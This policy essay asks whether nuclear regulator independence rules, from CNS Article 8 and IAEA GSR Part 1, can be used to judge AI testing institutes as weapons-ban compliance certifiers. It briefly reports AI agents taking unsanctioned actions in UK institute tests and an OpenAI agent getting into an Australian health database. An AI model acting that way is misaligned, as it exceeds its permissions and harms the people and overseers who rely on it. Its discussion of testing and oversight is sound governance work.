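# Nuclear regulatory independence rules as a model for AI compliance certifiers

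## What AI testing institutes do and what certifying compliance would add

Nuclear regulatory independence is the principle that the public body that licenses and inspects reactors should be separate from the ministries and companies that promote or use nuclear energy. Article 8 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires this of every state that joins. No comparable treaty covers artificial intelligence, but several governments run AI testing institutes, whose staff examine advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. If states ever agreed to ban AI help with weapons, someone in each country would have to certify that it was complying, and these institutes are the obvious candidates. Other states would then want to know how far to trust them. Nuclear law addresses a similar question about reactor regulators in detail, and its rules can serve as a standard for judging the institutes.

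### From a model to a test report

AI testing institutes need access to a model before they can test it. The strongest models are usually kept on their developers' servers, and before release nobody outside the company can use one without its consent. In the United States and Britain, developers give that consent through voluntary agreements. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now has a longer name and the acronym CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers it has agreements with. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Britain's AI Security Institute has early access to the main models of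 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The British minister for AI has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

Most public models refuse dangerous requests because their developers train them to refuse and add filters. Testers who saw only refusals would learn little about what a model knows, so developers frequently give the US centre versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. Testers then set questions and tasks in the areas of concern. These areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Separately, specialists attack the safeguards to see how well they hold. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve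 model security* describes such work with Anthropic and OpenAI, which both gave the British team non-public tools and details of their defences.

In these areas, testers look for weapons uplift, meaning help from an AI model that makes someone more able to build or use a weapon of mass destruction, or to mount a serious cyberattack. A model that only repeats a chemistry textbook's explanation of how toxins work adds almost nothing, but one that finds the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure may replace the experienced colleague whom a would-be poisoner lacks. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give the same task to two groups of people, one with the model and one with ordinary internet access, and compare how far each group gets. Question sets marked by experts are a cheaper substitute for these trials, which are slow and expensive.

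Someone must decide how much help from AI in developing a biological weapon counts as serious, and at which stage of the work. James Lewis, a security analyst, holds that biological weapons are easy to make and hard to use. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI makes sophisticated ones easier to design but no easier to use. An assessor who agreed would set a higher bar for serious help than one who worried mainly about design.

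The findings go to the government and to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before launch. Some are also published, such as the AI Security Institute's estimate that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can finish alone has been doubling every few months. The findings are advisory, so under a voluntary system a developer that dislikes them can release the model anyway and can decline to hand over the next one.

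### The supposed new task

Suppose a group of states agrees to ban developers on their territory from offering any model that gives serious weapons uplift. Each state names its testing institute as compliance certifier. At regular intervals, and before each major release, the institute attests that the state and its developers are complying with the ban. The other states use the certificate to decide whether to keep restraining their own developers.

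No such agreement exists as of early December 2026, and none appears close. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which 189 countries have joined, bans the weapons but has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The United States and China have made only limited progress on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled talks for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). By mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

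The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Donald Trump said afterwards that both favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what the phrase meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a more definite understanding, described by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that no major military operation should start without a human involved. That understanding concerns how armed forces use AI and does not cover the help that a commercial model might give to a poisoner or a hacker.

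According to Lewis, a real agreement would require a small number of parties with a shared sense of threat, like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis gave Washington and Moscow, and a shared desire to act on it. Lewis sees little interest in formal agreements at present and doubts that China or Russia wants a serious discussion. China might also negotiate mainly to slow the United States. In past talks on conventional arms, Lewis says, China deliberately proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Countries would face the same temptation when defining serious uplift, since the definition would determine whose models pass.

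An international inspectorate would avoid having states vouch for themselves, but it faces political opposition. In September France brought advanced AI before the UN Security Council, arguing that it makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise more accessible. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the same meeting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two months later a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft on the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). So if a ban came at all, national bodies might well have to do much of the checking.

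Certifying compliance would change the nature of the institutes' work. A test report covers one model under stated conditions. In July 2026, the British institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs with AI agents, but it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. eWEEK cautions that such results carry over only partly to normal use. A certifier would have to judge the model as customers receive it, including any tools and later updates the developer supplies. It would also have to cover every developer in the country, including any that has never volunteered a model. Finally, it would have to assert that a model cannot give dangerous answers. One dangerous answer would disprove that claim, but no finite number of harmless answers could prove it.

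A test report goes to people who can fix the problem, but a certificate would also have to go to foreign governments. A certifier that withheld one would be telling those governments that its own country may have broken its promise.

### A week before launch

A hypothetical case shows where a testing institute would come under pressure. A country has joined the ban, and its only world-class developer is about to launch a new model. The testing institute belongs to the industry ministry, which badly wants the launch and has arranged for its minister to speak at the event. Seven days before the launch, the institute's biologists report that the model, with its safeguards on, gave serious help with growing and handling a dangerous pathogen in 3 of 50 attempts.

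The developer installs a patch on Wednesday. The testers repeat their 50 attempts and get no harmful answer, but this does not establish that the patch worked. If it had only halved the true failure rate, from 6% to 3%, 50 independent attempts would still produce no harmful answer about one time in five (0.97 to the power of 50 is roughly 0.22). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a harmful answer. They would also need to try new kinds of attack, since a real attacker would adapt to the patch, and they have four days to do all of this.

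In this story, ministry officials can influence the institute's decision without ordering anyone to lie. They can ask whether the help was really serious, given what a determined student could find in a library. They can suggest a certificate that covers the patched model "on the evidence available", and mention that a foreign rival is launching in the same month. Each of these points is arguable because the threshold for serious uplift is a matter of judgement. The institute's director, whose budget and next appointment depend on the ministry, has a strong incentive to accept them, and signs the certificate on Sunday evening.

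Almost everyone with a say in the certificate benefits if it is clean. The developer can launch and earn revenue, the ministry gets a success for the industry it sponsors, and the government can show its treaty partners that it keeps its word without having given anything up. Even the partner governments avoid a quarrel, at least for now. The risk falls on people who might one day catch the disease, many of them in other countries with no vote in this one, and on any state that held back its own developers because it believed the certificate. The benefits of signing are also immediate and public, whereas the harm may never come, or may come years later and be hard to trace to one model. A director who refuses to sign is certain to face immediate trouble, and will probably never be able to prove that the refusal prevented anything.

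### Promotion, capture and three kinds of independence

The ministry in the example is engaged in promotion, which means any duty to expand, sell, fund or defend the technology under oversight. Most governments promote industries they think important, and this is not improper in itself, but it causes problems when the same body must also oversee the technology. The US centre has both kinds of duty. NIST's list of its duties includes testing models for dangerous abilities and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

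Regulatory capture is a different problem, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, whatever its legal duties. In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The prospect of a well-paid job can sway a regulator, but capture can also happen with little bad intent. Regulators learn most of what they know about an industry from the people in it, and after some years may see its difficulties much as those people do. Testing institutes regulate nobody, but they are still open to capture, because even an honest team has a motive to stay on good terms with a developer if it depends on that developer's goodwill for access to the next model.

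It matters whom a testing institute is independent from. An institute loses its independence from industry when a developer influences its results. The developer may withhold the strongest version of its model, hire away the best testers, or imply that future access depends on how tactfully the institute reports its findings. Governments have well-known tools to prevent this, including a legal power to demand access, public funding, and limits on what staff may own.

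Those tools do little to protect an institute from a ministry that promotes the industry. Even if the developer cooperates fully and the testers write an honest report, an official whose job is to make the industry grow can hold it back. The ministry's ordinary powers are enough, since it decides when the institute publishes, how many people it can hire and who leads it. The usual remedy is to move the institute to a ministry with no stake in the industry or out of the ministries altogether.

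Moving the body to another ministry does not help when the pressure comes from a president or prime minister, who stands above all the ministries. A leader who cares little about one company's profits may still want a clean certificate, because admitting a breach would embarrass the country and could release its rivals from their own promises. The body therefore needs protections that a leader cannot quickly undo, such as a fixed term for the director, a legal duty to publish, or regular review by foreigners. A compliance certifier would be especially exposed to this pressure, even if it were independent of the developers and the industry ministry, because it would be judging the conduct of its own state.

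### Why nuclear safety is the natural comparison

Governments regard both nuclear power and advanced AI as strategic, which is rarer among regulated industries than trouble with regulatory capture. They paid for much of the early development of reactors, and they sell them abroad as instruments of foreign policy. They talk about AI in similar terms. In the interview that AsiaOne carried, Bessent called the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". In the same article, Sarah Kreps, a scholar of technology policy at Cornell University, says that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competition, which makes it hard for them to act together.

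Failures in AI or nuclear power can also hurt people in countries that had no part in the decisions. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent built by OpenAI, an American company, had got into a government health statistics database, an incident that the Center on International Cooperation mentions. That incident was minor compared with the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl in April 1986. The Soviet state had designed the plant, ran it and supervised its safety, and it did not tell its neighbours about the explosion. It announced an accident only after radiation alarms went off at a power station in Sweden two days later. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994.

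## Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety commits states to common safety principles for civil nuclear power plants and requires them to report regularly to one another on how they apply them. A diplomatic conference in Vienna adopted it on 17 June 1994, and it came into force on 24 October 1996. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that both promotes peaceful nuclear energy and publishes safety standards for it, convened the talks and now acts as the treaty's secretariat. Governments drew up the Convention in the aftermath of Chernobyl and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, according to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024).

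By the early 1990s, the most urgent worry was the older Soviet-designed reactors in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. *Nuclear Safety* (1993), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that many lacked emergency core cooling or a structure to contain a radioactive release, and that many were in countries with no independent or effective regulator. By April 2026, the Convention had 98 parties: 97 states and Euratom, the European atomic energy community.

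### The wording, phrase by phrase

Article 8 builds on Article 7, which requires each party to have safety rules, a licensing system that prohibits operating a plant without a licence, inspections, and enforcement powers, including the power to revoke a licence. Under Article 8(1), each party must "establish or designate" a regulatory body to implement that framework. The word "designate" allows a government to name an existing body in any part of the state.

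The Centre for International Law's *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires the regulatory body to have "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources" for its assigned responsibilities. Authority here means legal power, and competence means technical skill. Article 7 sets the regulator's minimum work, so a government cannot meet the duty by assigning its regulator very little. But Article 8(1) gives no figures for staff or funding and does not say where the funding must come from, so a regulator that depended on a yearly grant from the energy ministry could satisfy it.

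Article 8(2) requires each party to take "the appropriate steps" to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any other body "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy". The treaty defines none of these terms.

"Appropriate steps" leaves the method to each government and is weaker than a plain duty to separate, because a government whose sensible measures had failed could argue that it had still complied. "Effective" makes the duty stricter, since a separation that existed only on an organisation chart would hardly be effective.

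The choice of the word "functions" matters most for governments that want to keep nuclear regulation and promotion in the same ministry. Two divisions of that ministry could comply if the officials who license plants decided without direction from the officials who promote them. Japan kept its regulator inside its industry ministry for a decade while it was a party to the Convention. By the same logic, moving a regulator to another ministry would not separate the functions if the promoters still made its decisions.

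"Any other body or organization" covers companies and laboratories as well as ministries. Because the sentence separates the regulator from "other" bodies, it does not expressly forbid the regulator itself to promote nuclear energy. The more sensible reading is that it does so implicitly, since a regulator with a duty to promote would share a function with the promoters, and their functions would not be separate.

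The word "utilization" extends the rule to users of nuclear energy. In many countries the state owns the electricity company that runs the reactors. A ministry that only held the company's shares, and never campaigned for nuclear power, would still be concerned with its use. The AI counterpart would be a defence or intelligence agency that runs advanced models for its own purposes.

Article 8 does not use the word "independent", although officials often describe it as a duty to have an independent regulator. The separation it requires is narrower than independence. It protects the regulator from the industry and the industry's ministry, but it may not protect the regulator from a president or prime minister who wants a particular answer, since neither is obviously a body concerned with promoting nuclear energy. The article also does not cover how a government appoints or dismisses the head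 of the regulator, or whether the regulator may publish its findings.

### Bodies that test but cannot license

Article 2 defines a regulatory body as one with legal authority to grant licences and to regulate the siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation or decommissioning of nuclear installations. A laboratory that examined reactor steel would fall outside this definition, regardless of the quality of its work. The American and British AI testing institutes cannot license models, so a rule with the same definition would not cover them.

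The closest nuclear equivalents of AI compliance certifiers are technical support organisations, expert bodies that carry out assessments for a regulator. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2002), some parties at the treaty's second review meeting reported that their regulators had no such organisation of their own, and the parties asked how these regulators obtained expertise without a conflict of interest. Nuclear law therefore allows someone other than the regulator to do the testing, but Article 14 keeps the review of safety assessments "under the authority of the regulatory body".

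A government that wanted its AI arrangements to fit this pattern could give the testing institute the power to block a release, or keep it as an adviser to a separate authority with that power. The definition allows either, since it refers to a "body or bodies". The name of the document would matter little, because Article 2 treats "any authorization" by which the regulator gives an applicant responsibility for a plant as a licence. A compliance certificate that a developer had to obtain before launch would serve a similar purpose. If the certificate only informed foreign governments, the institute that issued it would fall outside the separation rule despite facing the same conflicts of interest.

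### How the United States read the duty in 1995

President Clinton sent the Convention to the Senate in May 1995 with an article-by-article analysis, which appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995). The analysis covers Article 8 in three sentences. The department wrote that parties "must also ensure" that the functions are effectively separated, which is firmer than the treaty because it omits the words "appropriate steps". The department did not define separation or give an example of an arrangement that would fail.

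The department also advised that the United States needed no new legislation to comply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is separate from the Department of Energy, already licensed commercial reactors. In the same analysis, the department treated an experimental breeder reactor under the Department of Energy's jurisdiction as covered by the Convention, but the paragraph on Article 8 did not explain how separation would work there. American officials seem to have considered the country's general structure sufficient and expected other governments to make changes.

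The U.S. Department of State described the treaty as a "crucial political mechanism" for encouraging support for those governments' emerging regulators. It called the Convention an incentive convention, a term from the treaty's preamble. States would accept basic principles at once, then build up their domestic institutions and improve safety over time through repeated review, so having a weak regulator was a reason for a country to join.

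### Reports, questions and meetings

The parties check compliance with Article 8 as they do for the rest of the treaty. Each one writes a national report on what it has done to meet its obligations, the others send written questions, and all of them meet in Vienna, at intervals that should not exceed three years. For the tenth review meeting, in April 2026, reports were due by 1 September 2025, questions by 15 December and answers by 16 March 2026. The parties asked one another 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026).

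At the meeting, delegates divide into country groups that mix states with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Each country presents its report and takes further questions. The group, which includes that country, then agrees a review of it by consensus. France received more than 240 questions in the 2026 round, according to the French regulator ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). An ASNR official presented the French case, and an executive of the electricity company EDF added the operator's view. The group credited France with one good practice and nine areas of good performance. ASNR lists "the promotion of new reactors" as one of the nine, through a scheme for examining small reactor designs before a formal application. The wording may be a loose translation, but it is odd to commend this under a treaty that separates regulation from promotion.

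The process has no inspectors. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the parties acknowledged at their first meeting in 1999, and again in 2002 and 2008, that they had to rely on the accuracy and completeness of what each country told them. IAEA guidance recommends that the regulator prepare the national report, with input from the plant operators, so the account of whether a regulator is properly separate normally comes from the regulator itself.

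The Convention also sets no penalty for breaching Article 8. If two parties disagree about what the article means, Article 29 requires them to consult at a meeting. Article 27 makes the debates on national reports confidential, and the public summary of each meeting needs consensus, so any party can resist a sentence that embarrasses it. Many national reports still become public. Since the 2017 round, the secretariat has posted each one after the meeting unless the country objects.

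### What the parties concluded about separation

In 1999 the parties found that they all had a regulatory body. For some countries, delegates asked about the body's "effective independence", an IAEA phrase for a regulator's ability to make safety decisions without undue influence while remaining part of the state. The IAEA recorded that regulators generally appeared to act independently in practice, but that the parties thought strengthening their legal position was desirable in several cases and necessary in some. The parties also worried about countries where the regulator could not pay its staff nearly as much as the industry did.

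Three years later, several parties had restructured their regulators to fit the Convention more closely, and new laws generally aimed at greater legal independence. For some parties, the old questions were "still relevant". The parties now wanted several countries to improve in practice as well as in law, according to the IAEA.

The parties made their bluntest statement in April 2008, when they noted that in some countries the separation "may not be fully effective" and agreed that the matter needed further attention. They also discussed at length cases in which nuclear safety conflicts with producing something the public needs, as when a regulator wants to shut a plant in a cold winter and the government wants the electricity. The IAEA's *Summary Report of the 4th Review Meeting of the Contracting Parties* (2008) records no solution to that problem and names no country whose separation was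 in doubt. Japan, whose regulator was still inside the industry ministry, took part in the meeting.

The Fukushima accident followed in March 2011. The IAEA reported that a ministerial conference that June identified regulatory independence as one area where states could improve the Convention. In August 2012, 64 of the 75 parties at the time held an extraordinary meeting on the lessons of the accident. They agreed that future national reports should cover how each country protects its regulator from undue influence. Where appropriate, the reports should also cover any IRRS mission, a visit in which foreign regulators review a country's regulator at that country's invitation.

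An annex to the IAEA's *Final Summary Report* (2012) goes further than Article 8(2), but it only encourages parties to follow it. It covers the regulator's freedom to base its judgements on science and to take enforcement action, and the regulator's separation from any entity whose interests could "unduly influence" its decisions. It also specifies that "utilisation" includes electricity production.

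Switzerland had proposed a binding version. Its amendment would have added two paragraphs to Article 8, requiring each party to have outside experts review its regulator periodically and to make the regulator's findings and decisions public. It would also have deleted the rule that keeps the review debates confidential. The meeting referred the proposal to a working group, and Article 8 still has only two paragraphs. An amendment to the treaty needs either consensus or two successive two-thirds votes, then ratification by three quarters of the parties, and it binds only those that ratify it. In February 2015, a diplomatic conference considered a different Swiss amendment, on reactor design, and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

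The 2017 review meeting focused on the effectiveness of regulators, among other subjects, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group. The pandemic prevented the 2020 meeting, so the parties next reviewed one another in 2023.

At the latest meeting, in April 2026, the separation of regulators from promoters of nuclear energy was not among the five common issues the parties identified. They discussed regulatory independence under staffing, observing that it depends on stable funding. The public summary gives only totals for the 164 challenges and 57 suggestions that the country groups recorded, so readers cannot tell whether any concerned Article 8(2). Eleven parties did not attend, thirteen submitted no report, and the IAEA noted that a relatively high number had only partly met their review obligations.

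The 2026 meeting also dealt with a loss of regulatory control that the drafters of Article 8 had hardly foreseen. Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant prevents Ukraine's authorities from exercising effective regulatory control there, according to the *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026). The consensus summary refers only to "one Contracting Party" that had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict, with a footnote on the disagreement.

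### The debate about weakness

Critics called the treaty too weak before it was finished. In 1993 GAO auditors interviewed representatives of 24 states. Three wanted binding technical standards and international oversight, and two of them also favoured mandatory inspections. These three came from countries that had no nuclear power but neighboured countries that did. The other 21 opposed binding standards and international oversight, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty, and all but one of their countries had plants running or under construction. Governments' positions thus closely followed their interest in either avoiding inspection or being protected from a neighbour's accident. The director of the IAEA's nuclear safety division warned that opponents of nuclear power could easily dismiss the convention as lacking in substance.

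American officials replied that the countries with dangerous reactors, which most needed to join, probably would not sign a strict treaty they could not obey. They added that binding standards would sink to the lowest level everyone could accept. Two of the three dissenters disagreed with this last point, because Western plants already exceeded the proposed standards and the purpose was to bring other plants up to them.

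The American prediction about membership held up well. By 2010 every country operating civil power reactors had joined, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010). Iran later started up its reactor at Bushehr and was still outside the treaty in April 2026. But nobody can know how many states would have stayed out under a stricter text, and the officials who predicted that states would stay out also preferred the looser text for their own country.

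It is harder to show that peer pressure changes anything. GAO told Congress in March 1999 that this remained unclear, according to the abstract of its report *Nuclear Safety*. The restructured regulators of 2002 are evidence that it does, but some European governments were also facing nuclear safety reviews then because they were preparing to join the European Union. In the 2010 survey, parties ranked the duty to have a strong, independent regulator among the treaty's most useful parts. Only 32 of 64 parties replied, and they were judging a system they had made themselves, less than a year before Fukushima. Half of them also said that the lack of performance measures limited the treaty's usefulness. Without such measures, parties at a review meeting have no agreed way to tell whether a regulator has become more separate since the last meeting.

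The argument about lost members also fits some parts of the treaty better than others. A poor country might well refuse a treaty that required it to rebuild or close its reactors within a few years. Separating a regulator from a ministry costs far less, and the main obstacle is that ministers lose control. Fear of losing members can explain why the treaty has no penalties, but it is a weaker excuse for secret debates and for summaries that name nobody. The Swiss amendment would have addressed the secrecy and added outside review without imposing any sanction.

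The European Union has a stricter rule than Article 8, though it covers fewer states. Its nuclear safety directive, adopted in June 2009, drew partly on the Convention, and members had until July 2011 to write it into national law. The directive requires regulators to be functionally separate from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy, and the European Commission can take governments that don't comply to court. The Union could make the rule enforceable in this way because its members had already accepted a common court, which the parties to the Convention have never done.

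## The IAEA independence requirements as seven tests

Article 8 of the treaty deals with separation in a single sentence, and the IAEA's safety standards supply much of the missing detail. The most relevant standard is *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016), a 42-page set of requirements on how a government should set up and protect its regulator. It is known as GSR Part 1 because it is the first part of the IAEA's General Safety Requirements. GSR Part 1 lists the conditions that make a regulator independent, in enough detail to serve as tests for other kinds of body.

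### Whom the requirements bind

The IAEA publishes its standards at three levels. Safety Fundamentals state principles. Safety Requirements, such as GSR Part 1, use "shall" to state what must happen, and Safety Guides use "should" to recommend how to do it. A country may depart from a guide if it takes equivalent measures. The most relevant guide here is *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (GSG-12, 2018).

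GSR Part 1 does not legally bind most national regulators, even though it uses the word "shall". Under the IAEA's Statute, the standards bind the agency in its own operations and states in operations that the agency assists. Otherwise, states can use them as a reference for their own rules, and many have adopted them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety contains similar duties that bind its parties. A government that ignored a paragraph of GSR Part 1 would not automatically breach Article 8 of the convention, though the IAEA recommends the standards to treaty parties for judging their own performance.

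The 2016 text, Revision 1, replaced the 2010 edition and is still current. In March 2025, *Safety Standards in development*, by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, listed revisions of the IAEA's requirements on radioactive waste and on emergencies, but none of GSR Part 1 or GSG-12.

### Independence inside the state

Requirement 3 obliges the government to establish a regulator through the legal system and give it the authority, competence and resources it needs. Under Requirement 4, the government must also ensure that the regulator is effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from entities whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence those decisions. Requirement 17 applies to the regulator itself, which must work in a way that does not compromise its independence. A regulator that let a power company draft its findings would breach Requirement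 17 even if the government had met all its own obligations.

According to paragraph 2.7, an independent regulator will not be entirely separate from other parts of government. The IAEA explains in GSG-12 that a regulator cannot be absolutely independent because it works within the state's laws and budget. A government may therefore choose the regulator's head, set its total budget and change the law it applies. Ministers compromise the regulator's independence when they use those powers to obtain a particular decision about a particular plant. By this standard, whether an AI certifier is a government testing institute or a private laboratory does not by itself determine whether it is independent.

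The word "undue" makes the standard harder to apply, since ministers and companies are entitled to argue with a regulator. GSG-12 helps somewhat by explaining that independence is meant to let a regulator judge and enforce without unwarranted pressure from interests that may conflict with safety. A minister who sends the regulator new evidence about a reactor's cooling system is exerting influence that serves safety, but mentioning the next election can't be justified that way.

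Paragraph 2.8 sets six conditions for effective independence. Condition (e) requires that the regulator be able to give independent advice and reports to government bodies, with access to the highest levels of government. This contact with politicians supports independence because a regulator that can speak only to the ministry above it depends on that ministry to pass on bad news.

In GSG-12, the IAEA treats the same direct line as a means of accountability, because leaders can use it to question the regulator. They could also use it to send instructions, so the guide warns that accountability should not compromise the regulator's safety decisions and recommends legal protections against undue interference in them.

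### Where each test comes from

A body passes the **legal authority test** if a law establishes it and empowers it to demand information and access and to require correction. The test is based on Requirement 3 and paragraphs 2.8(a) and 2.13. Under paragraph 2.13, the regulator must be able to demand all necessary safety information, including suppliers' trade secrets, and to inspect the premises of designers, manufacturers and contractors. GSR Part 1 also provides for inspectors to enter any facility at any time, within safety limits, and sometimes unannounced. A regulator that needed permission would see only what the operator was willing to show. For an AI tester, the equivalent of access to a supplier's trade secrets would be access to a model with its safeguards removed.

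Under the **separation test**, the body and its duties must be kept apart from promotion. The test combines Article 8(2) with Requirement 4 and paragraph 2.9. Article 8(2) leaves some doubt about whether a regulator may itself promote nuclear energy, but paragraph 2.9 largely removes that doubt by forbidding the government to give the regulator any responsibility that might compromise or conflict with regulating safety. Because of the word "might", a critic need not show that a promotional duty has already distorted a decision. Requirement 4 is also broader than the treaty because it covers entities that have an interest in the regulator's decisions but don't promote or use nuclear energy, such as a finance ministry that has guaranteed the loans for a new reactor.

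The **outside-pressure test** is whether the body can reach and keep its own judgements despite political, economic and industry pressure. Paragraph 2.8(c) requires independent judgement at every stage of a plant's life, including during accidents. Paragraph 2.8(d) requires the regulator to be free from "any pressures associated with political circumstances or economic conditions", and from pressure by government departments, licence holders or others. No law can stop people from trying to pressure the regulator, so a fair test is what they can do if it refuses.

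The **resources test**, from paragraphs 2.8(a) and (b), is whether the body has enough money and competent staff for its task. In GSG-12 the IAEA recommends that officials responsible for promoting or operating nuclear technology have no say in approving the regulator's budget. Industry fees may fund the regulator, but its budget should not depend on fines, because that would give it a financial reason to find violations. The government may set the total budget as long as the regulator decides how to spend it.

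Competence belongs in a test of independence because a regulator that cannot check an operator's calculations has to trust them. GSG-12 allows a regulator to use outside experts if its own staff can frame the questions and judge the answers. If a regulator sets up a dedicated technical support organisation, the IAEA recommends limiting the regulator's control over the organisation's work so that its experts can pursue an investigation until they have a definite answer. An AI testing institute that advised a separate licensing authority would need the same freedom.

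OECD researchers surveyed 48 public regulators in 26 countries and found that 88% received their budgets one year at a time, an arrangement they thought could increase the risk of undue influence. Annual budgets are so common that a body should not fail the test just for having one, but it could fail because of who approves the budget.

The **staff-interest test** is whether staff are free of interests in those they assess. Paragraph 2.10 rules out any direct or indirect interest beyond what regulation requires. Shares in a licence holder are a direct interest, and a spouse's contract with one is indirect. The prospect of a job with a licence holder is harder to classify because it may be only a hope, but it can affect judgement just as much. More than half of the regulators in the OECD survey placed no restrictions on where professional staff worked before or after their time in office.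 Many people who understand advanced AI models have worked for the companies that build them and may still own shares from that time, so an institute that hires them needs rules on selling those shares or standing aside.

The **reporting test**, drawn from paragraphs 2.8(e) and (f), is whether the body can advise the highest levels of government independently and deal directly with foreign counterparts. Hungary's nuclear regulator is a clear example of the domestic half because it reports directly to Parliament. Foreign reviewers found that this special legal status allowed a high level of effective independence, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

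The foreign half is weaker than it appears because paragraph 2.8(f) is about cooperation and the exchange of regulatory experience, and GSG-12 places such cooperation "under agreements made by the government". An inspector may therefore tell a foreign colleague about a cracked pipe, but the paragraph does not entitle the regulator to tell other governments that its own government has broken a promise.

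The **state-operator test** is whether, where the state itself carries on the regulated activity, the body is separate from the part of the state that does so. Paragraph 2.11 requires the regulator to be separate from, and effectively independent of, any government department or agency that holds a licence. Requirement 4 also calls for effective independence, but only for functional separation. Paragraph 2.11 does not limit the separation to functions, so a ministry that ran reactors could hardly keep their regulator in another of its divisions. Military activities are outside the scope of GSR Part 1, so paragraph 2.11 covers a state power company or research laboratory but not a navy.

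### Publishing findings and dismissing heads

Paragraph 2.8 does not mention publication, so a regulator could meet all six of its conditions and keep every finding secret. Requirement 36, later in GSR Part 1, partly addresses this. Under it, the regulator must promote ways of informing and consulting the public about radiation risks and about its own processes and decisions, but the requirement does not oblige it to publish every assessment.

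GSG-12 connects publication with independence more directly. It suggests procedures for recording and circulating decisions, with their legal and technical justification, as a legal protection against interference. An official who wants to soften a finding then has to overrule reasons that outsiders can read. The guide also recommends that regulators inform the public regularly and after abnormal events, and suggests that they publish the results of audits and peer reviews.

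All of this is subject to commercial confidentiality and information security. The security exception would matter more for AI than it usually does for reactors, because a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen might help an attacker. An institute could still publish its verdict, the threshold it used and how many attempts it made.

Neither GSR Part 1's paragraphs on independence nor GSG-12's recommendations on it include a rule on how a government appoints or dismisses the regulator's head. This omission is serious because a minister who can dismiss the head at will has little need for subtler pressure. Practice in other fields suggests a reasonable standard. The *RSCAS Regulatory Agencies Report 2009* (2009) drew on answers from 175 regulators in 88 countries, in fields such as food safety, finance and telecommunications. Typically, the head served a fixed, renewable five-year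 term and could be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to the regulator's decisions. However, a renewable term still gives a head who wants reappointment some reason to please whoever grants it.

Who appoints a regulator's head is less useful for grading. In the OECD survey, the executive branch chose the head of most regulators, parliaments chose 15% of heads, and only eight regulators used a search committee to find a new chair. If appointment by ministers counted as a failure, most regulators would fail. The outside-pressure test therefore gives weight to a fixed term and to protection against dismissal over a decision. Both criteria come from common practice, since the IAEA requires neither.

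### How the grades work

Each body gets a grade for its rules, based on its laws, charters, budgets and formal agreements, and a second grade for its practice where its conduct differs from those rules. *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (2003), by an IAEA advisory group, similarly recommends putting the principles of independence in law and then following them up through systematic management of the regulator's work.

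| Test | Pass on paper | Partial on paper | Fail on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A statute creates the body and gives it power over information, access and correction | A statute gives only some of these powers, or leaves correction to another authority | Access and correction depend on the consent of those under assessment |
| Separation | No promoter directs the body, and it has no promotional duty | The body sits among promoters but the law shields its decisions, or it has a minor promotional duty | A promoter can direct its decisions, or promotion is one of its main duties |
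| Outside pressure | Outsiders cannot change its findings, its head has a fixed term and protection from dismissal over decisions, and it must publish reasons | Some of these protections exist | None of these protections exists |
| Resources | The law defines the funding, neutral officials approve it and the body allocates it | Neutral officials approve it but its source is insecure, or promoters approve it under a firm long-term commitment | Promoters or operators can set the budget as they like |
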